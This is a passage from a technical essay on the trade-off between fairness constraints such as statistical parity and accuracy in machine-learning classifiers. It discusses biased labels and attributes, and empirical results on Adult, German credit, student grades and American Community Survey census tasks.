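| 30 with a career break | With parity | 90.0% | 87.5% |

The recruiter wrongs the same number of women in both cases. Parity raises true accuracy by almost 17 points when the mistakes are random, but lowers it by 2.5 points when they follow a pattern. An algorithm that applied what it had learned about qualified men to the women could do better.

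Blum and Stangl also consider reweighing without a constraint. It works when only people are missing or only labels are changed, but it can fail when both happen. For example, suppose 30 of 120 women are qualified, and the same share of men. If a recruiter marks 15 of the qualified women as unqualified, and 60 of the 90 unqualified women are missing from the records, 60 women remain, 15 of them with positive labels. Their positive rate is still a quarter, the same as the men's, so reweighing changes nothing, although half of the qualified women have the wrong label.

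### If the labels are right and the attributes are worse

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct and that bias enters through the attributes, which are noisier for the disadvantaged group and so make its qualified and unqualified members harder to tell apart. Their main results are for equal opportunity, and they mention statistical parity only as a possible extension.

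Their example uses exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Half of each group is qualified. The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. At these marks, 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 can achieve equal opportunity, since 2.3% of its qualified people would then fail too. But the share of its unqualified people who pass would rise from 6.7% to 15.9%, and the group's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

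Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an ideal dataset on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also average 0 in the ideal dataset. A pass mark of 2 is then best for both groups, and there is no trade-off. They conclude that one should measure accuracy on ideal, unbiased data.

This is the weakest of the three replies for judging a measured loss. The ideal data exist only as a mathematical construction, and several versions can satisfy the theorem. The exam takers' actual scores don't change, so if an employer lowers the pass mark, 15.9% of the unqualified people in that group will pass. The example also has no bearing on statistical parity, because half of each group already passes under the two original pass marks.

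Their practical suggestion, to collect another attribute, is more useful. This makes predictions for the disadvantaged group more accurate if the new attribute carries information about the label that the existing attributes lack. In their example, a second test on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2 would lower that group's error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

### Changing labels on Adult and German credit

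Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, deliberately changed labels in two of the three datasets. They compared men and women on Adult, and borrowers above and below 30 on German credit. Some experiments changed positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group, and others changed negative labels to positive in the advantaged group. They trained logistic regression on the altered labels, with and without the reductions method, and tested it on the original labels. They averaged the results over 10 runs on Adult and 30 on German credit.

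When the training labels were biased, the classifiers with a fairness constraint were sometimes more accurate than the unconstrained one. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that the constraints stop a classifier from fitting the altered labels too closely. On Adult, there may also be a simpler reason. Changing 60% of the women's positive labels would cut the share of women with positive labels from 10.9% to 4.4%, and an unconstrained classifier would then accept hardly any women. A parity constraint makes the classifier accept more women, and even if it accepts too many, its predictions can be closer to the original labels.

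The experiment shows that parity can partly undo a known bias. It cannot be used to test whether the original labels in Adult or German credit were biased, because Liao and Naghizadeh treat those labels as correct.

They also found that wrong labels have little effect on parity itself. On Adult, the prediction gap on the test data hardly changed as they altered more labels. Under an equal opportunity constraint, however, the gap in true positive rates grew by about 5 points for every 10% of low-income men they relabelled as high-income. Parity depends only on how many people the classifier accepts, and a wrong label does not change that count. Errors in the attributes do change it, and the paper's theory shows that they can break parity.

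A classifier can satisfy statistical parity and still be too strict. In the theoretical model, bias that changes positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group raises the threshold for both groups.

Legast, Fouss and Calders also add known amounts of bias to real data, but they start from datasets with small gaps and treat those datasets as models of a fair world. They report that how well an intervention works depends on the type of bias and on other characteristics of the dataset. A result from changed labels on Adult may therefore not hold for another dataset, or for data in which people are missing.

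### A dataset with judgements and grades

In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders argue that simulated bias is unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. They built a student dataset with two labels for each pupil, one based on people's judgements of the pupil and the other on the pupil's actual grades. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), they report that the people who made the judgements were biased against men.

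A researcher can train a fair classifier on the judgements, as an organisation with biased records would have to, and then test it on the grades. This largely answers Kamiran and Calders's objection, because the researcher does not have to guess who was mislabelled, so the test does not favour methods that rely on the same guess. Real people also made the mistakes in the judgements, and they may well misjudge some kinds of pupil more than others, which can matter a lot, as the career-break example shows.

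The grades do not have to satisfy parity, though. In the UCI file for Portuguese, 81.2% of boys and 86.9% of girls passed. Suppose that biased judges expected only 71% of the boys to pass but were right about the girls' rate. The gap in their judgements would be about 16 points, of which 10 would be bias. A parity constraint would remove all 16 points, almost 6 more than the bias. A classifier with that constraint could predict the grades more accurately than an unconstrained one and still do worse than a method that removed only the 10 points.

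Lenders and Calders describe the fair labels as the ones people deserve. It is a further assumption that students deserve the grades they get, since teachers can be biased too.

### What the labels in the three datasets record

If a label is wrong, part of the measured loss in accuracy is an artefact. A label can also be a correct record of unequal circumstances, in which case the loss is real, although a law or a sense of justice may still be a good reason to accept it.

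The Adult dataset records reported income, but under-reporting cannot plausibly explain the gap between men's and women's rates of positive labels. About 1,770 women in the data have the positive label, which means an income above $50,000. For women to match the men's rate, another 3,150 women must have earned more than $50,000 but reported less, while the men reported accurately.

Unequal pay is a more likely cause. Kamiran and Calders give US wages as an example of data from a biased process, noting that women's pay rose from 62% of men's in 1970 to 80% in 2004. But a woman whose employer underpays her does have a low income. Her label is correct for predicting what she earns, perhaps to judge whether she can afford a loan, but misleading if an employer uses it to measure what her work is worth. Whether accuracy is the right measure on Adult therefore depends on how the predictions are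 used, and the dataset has no real use that could settle the question.

The labels in German credit record whether borrowers kept to their contracts, which leaves less room for prejudice than somebody's opinion of them would. Younger borrowers may have had lower savings or less help from their families, as in the mortgage example, in which case the labels would be correct. A bigger worry is that the data leave out the applicants the bank rejected. Blum and Stangl's counterexample shows that parity does not reliably correct for this omission.

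The student files record final grades, and grading involves judgement. If teachers marked boys and girls differently for the same work, the labels would be wrong in the way Wick and colleagues describe. The earlier grades, G1 and G2, might have the same bias. A classifier that uses them could then reach very high accuracy partly by predicting how teachers mark.

A small bias in grading would be enough to produce the gap in pass rates. If 15 of the 50 boys who failed Portuguese had deserved to pass, boys and girls would have had almost the same pass rate. The 2.4 points of accuracy that a perfect classifier appears to lose under parity would then be entirely an artefact of the grading, provided that the classifier passed those same 15 boys. The grades alone are not enough to tell whether this happened, but a school could find out by having someone re-mark the exam papers without knowing who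 wrote them.

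## Do the patterns hold on other and newer data?

On other datasets, closing a gap between groups usually lowers accuracy too. Widening the label gap in a dataset while changing nothing else increases the accuracy loss. But the label gap does not reliably predict which of two datasets will have the larger loss. On newer census data, the same constraint on the same task lowers accuracy by less than 1% in some US states and by nearly 5% in others.

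### Gaps of about 40 points

The hardest early cases are the Dutch census and Communities and Crimes datasets, where Kamiran and Calders' decision trees had prediction gaps of 35 and 40 points, more than twice as wide as on Adult. The Dutch data cover 60,420 people. Communities and Crimes covers 1,994 American communities, grouped by whether they have larger or smaller Black populations, and the task is to predict which have a lot of violent crime. Kamiran and Calders report that their methods cut both gaps considerably while losing "only very little accuracy".

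They plot the accuracies without listing them, but the theory suggests losses larger than most people would call "very little". If the two groups in each dataset are the same size and the tree is right 80% of the time, Theorem 2 predicts that closing the whole gap with random reversals would lower accuracy by 10.5 points on the Dutch census and 12 points on Communities and Crimes. Measured losses on Adult were a little under 60% of the theorem's prediction, and the same ratio here would give losses of about 6 and 7 points. A loss of 6 points is easy to overlook on the Dutch plots, where the vertical scale runs from 50% to 85%. "Very little" is a fairer description of the loss relative to the gap removed, which would be about 1.7 points of accuracy per 10 points of gap, not much more than the 1.3 on Adult.

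Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, compared six datasets on a common scale, which they call the price of fairness. Their models predict numbers, such as a crime rate or a probability, and they score them by squared error. The fairness penalty compares pairs of people, one from each group, whose labels are similar, and it grows as the predictions for the two people move apart. In the group version, differences in opposite directions cancel out. In the individual version they do not. With α for the share of the unconstrained model's penalty that the designer still allows,

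price of fairness at α = lowest squared error within that limit / squared error of the unconstrained model

A price of 1.2 at α = 0.5 would mean that halving the penalty raises the squared error by 20%.

Berk and colleagues found that tightening the fairness constraint raised the error only mildly on COMPAS and on a dataset of prison sentences, but steadily on Communities and Crimes and on Law School. When they required a single model for both sexes, group fairness added more error on Law School, but individual fairness added less on Adult. They conclude that the trade-off depends on the domain and that their results offer no "universals".

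Their price-of-fairness figures do not directly test the claim about label gaps, because a perfect predictor has a fairness penalty close to zero no matter how wide the label gap is. A low price can also mean that the unconstrained model was only slightly more accurate than a constant prediction. Predicting the same number for everybody satisfies the constraint, so the price cannot exceed the error of the best constant prediction divided by the error of the unconstrained model. This limit is 1.11 for a model that explains 10% of the variation in the outcome and 2.5 for one that explains 60%.

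### The same task in different states and years

Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. They defined five prediction tasks for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. The table gives the 2018 nationwide accuracy of gradient-boosted trees, the family of methods that includes XGBoost. Predicting the more common label for everyone satisfies parity, so the last column gives the largest accuracy loss that parity could require, in percentage points.

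| Task | Majority baseline | Gradient-boosted trees | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% | 16.6 |
| Public health insurance (low incomes, under 65) | 70.2% | 78.5% | 8.3 |
| Same address a year earlier (ages 18 to 35) | 73.6% | 75.7% | 2.1 |
| In employment | 56.7% | 78.5% | 21.8 |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% | 8.7 |

For the address task, these trees could not lose more than 2.1 points even if the label gap were enormous.

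On the income task, Ding and colleagues compared white and Black Americans. They tried setting a separate threshold for each group. They also tried an older method, learned fair representations, which replaces people's attributes with a new description meant to hide which group they belong to. They applied each method once to the whole country and once state by state.

| Method | Accuracy before and after | Prediction gap before and after | Accuracy lost per 10 points of gap removed |
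|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, whole country | 81.7%, 79.2% | 17.7, 0.3 | 1.4 points |
| Separate thresholds, state by state | 82.8%, 80.2% | 16.9, −0.6 | 1.5 points |
| Learned representations, whole country | 81.7%, 78.7% | 17.7, 16.6 | 27 points |
| Learned representations, state by state | 82.8%, 79.4% | 16.9, 14.0 | 12 points |

The thresholds reduced accuracy at nearly the same rate as the methods tested on Adult, although the data are 24 years newer and the groups are different. The 2.5-point loss may still be larger than necessary. The loss never has to exceed the smaller group's share times the gap, so if Black people make up less than about 14% of the two groups combined, parity can be reached with a smaller loss of accuracy.

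The results for single states are less uniform. Separate thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Learned representations narrowed the gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. When Ding and colleagues adjusted a classifier to parity in one state and tested it in another, the gap could reappear. The year of the data made less difference than the state. When they trained classifiers on the 2014 data and tested them on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the gap stayed almost constant, with or without an intervention. However, four years is a short period for testing whether conclusions from the 1994 records in Adult still hold.

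Their experiment with income cut-offs on the rebuilt Adult data is closer to a controlled test because the people and their attributes stay the same. Parity lowered accuracy more with cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000. But moving the cut-off changes the share of people with the positive label as well as the label gap. Near the median income, that share is about half, so the majority baseline is lower and the classifier has more accuracy to lose.

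### How much of the loss comes from the method

Learned representations lost 3 points of accuracy on the national income data and removed only 1.1 points of the gap, so a large loss can come from the method itself. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared methods to find out which lose more accuracy than necessary. They trained 11,000 models on the five census tasks and a survey of medical spending, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They measured fairness by equalized odds between racial groups.

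Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier studies were wrong to compare fairness methods that started from classifiers of different quality, and to compare strict constraints with loose ones. To correct the first mistake, they take a classifier trained under a fairness constraint and choose new group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This "unprocessing" shows how accurate the classifier's scores would be without the constraint. To correct the second, they adjust thresholds to meet any chosen fairness tolerance and compare methods at the same tolerance.

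On every dataset, the most accurate model, with its thresholds adjusted, matched or beat all the other models at every tolerance. On three of the five census tasks, that model came from a fairness method that happened to produce better scores. For statistical parity, Lipton and colleagues' theorem already supports using group thresholds when the scores are accurate. Ding and colleagues had conjectured that no method would beat group thresholds on the census data under either criterion. Cruz and Hardt's experiments support the conjecture for equalized odds.

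The gap can also be larger when more groups are compared, because there are more pairs of groups that can differ widely. On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 38 points when Cruz and Hardt compared four racial groups, but 16 points when they compared only Black and white people.

The trade-off remains with the newest models. Kenfack and colleagues tested tabular foundation models on 120 census tasks, which combine Ding and colleagues' five prediction problems with three protected attributes and eight states. The table gives averages over all the tasks.

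| Model | Accuracy | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness training | 77.0% | 12.1 points |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points |
| Fair foundation model, weight 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points |
| Fair foundation model, weight 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points |
| Fair foundation model, weight 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points |

The strictest fair model is 8.2 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, and its gap is 6.2 points smaller. At that rate, reaching parity would reduce accuracy about ten times as much as on Adult. But much of the accuracy difference comes from the fair models' small, simple network rather than from fairness training. On ten of the tasks, the same network without fairness training was about as accurate as the fair model with a weight of 0.7.

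Raising the weight from 0.7 to 25 is harder to justify. It lowers accuracy by 4.1 points and narrows the gap by only 1.8. Reversing predictions in the smaller group could narrow the gap by the same amount while lowering accuracy by at most 0.9 points, because that group is never more than half of the people. The heavier weight must therefore be erasing information that helps predict the label. Part of the remaining gap is probably noise. The test sets have roughly 700 to 2,400 people, and some tasks compare Black and white residents of Maine, where few Black people live. The average absolute gap there would stay above zero even under exact parity.

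The older reductions method did well on Kenfack and colleagues' 12 other tasks. At the tolerance that left the smallest gap, it lowered XGBoost's accuracy only from 78.0% to 77.7%, a loss of 0.8 points per 10 points of gap removed. This slightly overstates its performance, because they picked that tolerance on the test data. The fair foundation model with a weight of 0.7 had a smaller gap but was only 75.2% accurate. It was better at ranking people, scoring 0.80 against 0.70 for the reductions method, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

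### When there are few places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied systems that help public agencies decide who gets limited help. They found negligible trade-offs across several policy areas, regardless of the number of places available, the year or the relative size of the groups. They measured fairness by equal recall, which means finding the same share of the people in need in each group. A system with equal recall can still select a much larger share of one group if need is more common there. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, so enforcing it could reduce accuracy much more in the same programme.

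*Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) examines how the number of places limits the loss of accuracy. If that number is fixed, a designer can change the result only through swaps, in which one person loses a place and another gains it. The paper puts the maximum loss at the acceptance rate, or 5 points for a programme that accepts 5% of people. The correct maximum is twice that, 10 points, because one swap can turn two correct predictions into mistakes. In the paper's experiments, the loss was usually largest when the acceptance rate was close to the one an unconstrained classifier would choose, and smaller when places were much scarcer or more plentiful.

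A small loss of accuracy can still be serious for such a programme. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and 40 of the places go to people who need help. If fairness requires ten swaps that each replace a person in need with someone who is not, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the share of places that go to people in need falls from 80% to 60%.

Goethals and colleagues also provide the most direct test of the claim about label gaps, because they changed one feature of the data at a time. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy more when the groups' rates of positive labels differed more, and less when they added noise to everyone's data. Both results agree with the theory. The relation between label gap and accuracy loss was weaker across real datasets. The loss was very small on Law School despite its large label gap. Most law students pass the bar exam, so a classifier that accepts nearly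 everybody can be both accurate and close to parity. The loss was larger on CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of celebrities.

Another rule of thumb fails for statistical parity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites work by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel for the rule that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy only slightly when the protected attribute adds little predictive information to the other attributes. In one of Menon and Williamson's examples, a single number determines both the label and the group, so knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction, but parity still lowers accuracy by 50 points.

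### From three datasets to many

Research still relies on a few datasets. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 papers that combine fairness between groups with similar treatment of similar people. Its table lists Adult and German credit in nine papers each and COMPAS in eight. The text says that each appears in about 20% of the studies, but that figure seems to be each dataset's share of all the datasets listed. Thirteen of the 16 papers use at least one of the three, and only one uses student data of the kind discussed here. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) also finds that Adult and German credit are the most common choices, and warns that an approach that works in one domain may not work in another.

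Adult, German credit and student performance cannot establish a general relation between the label gap and the loss. Even with exact measurements, three datasets would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. They also differ in group sizes, in how predictable the labels are and in how far a classifier can improve on the majority baseline, and any of these differences could explain the order. More fundamentally, only Adult has a measured loss that is clearly larger than the noise. The losses of one to three points for the other two are estimates from formulas that assume the loss is proportional to the gap, so using them as evidence would be circular.

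Three datasets are enough to disprove a universal rule, and Adult alone shows that statistical parity can reduce accuracy. Estimating how the accuracy loss varies with the label gap would require many datasets that differ mainly in that gap. The 50 states in the census data come closer to this, since the survey, task and attributes are the same in each.

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison so far. It uses 44 datasets, with 118 to 3.2 million records each, and pairs them with different protected attributes to make 136 cases. Simson and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression and seven fairness methods on each case, with five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models. Many interventions changed accuracy and fairness by no more than one point. Simson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods were ineffective in those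 cases, although some of the fairness gaps may have been small to begin with. Where the methods did have an effect, better fairness often came with worse predictions.

No method was best on all 44 datasets. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, but they applied group thresholds to the best of 1,000 models, whereas Simson and colleagues applied them to a logistic regression. Some of the datasets are also so small that chance could easily change the ranking of the methods.

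Simson and colleagues then tried to predict how well each method would work from the characteristics of the dataset. The most useful characteristic overall was how accurately the protected attribute can be predicted from the others. The difference between the groups' rates of positive labels was very important for some methods and negligible for others. These results are for equalized odds, where in theory this difference has no direct role, so they are weak evidence against its importance under statistical parity. The 136 cases also overlap because many share a dataset, and nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.
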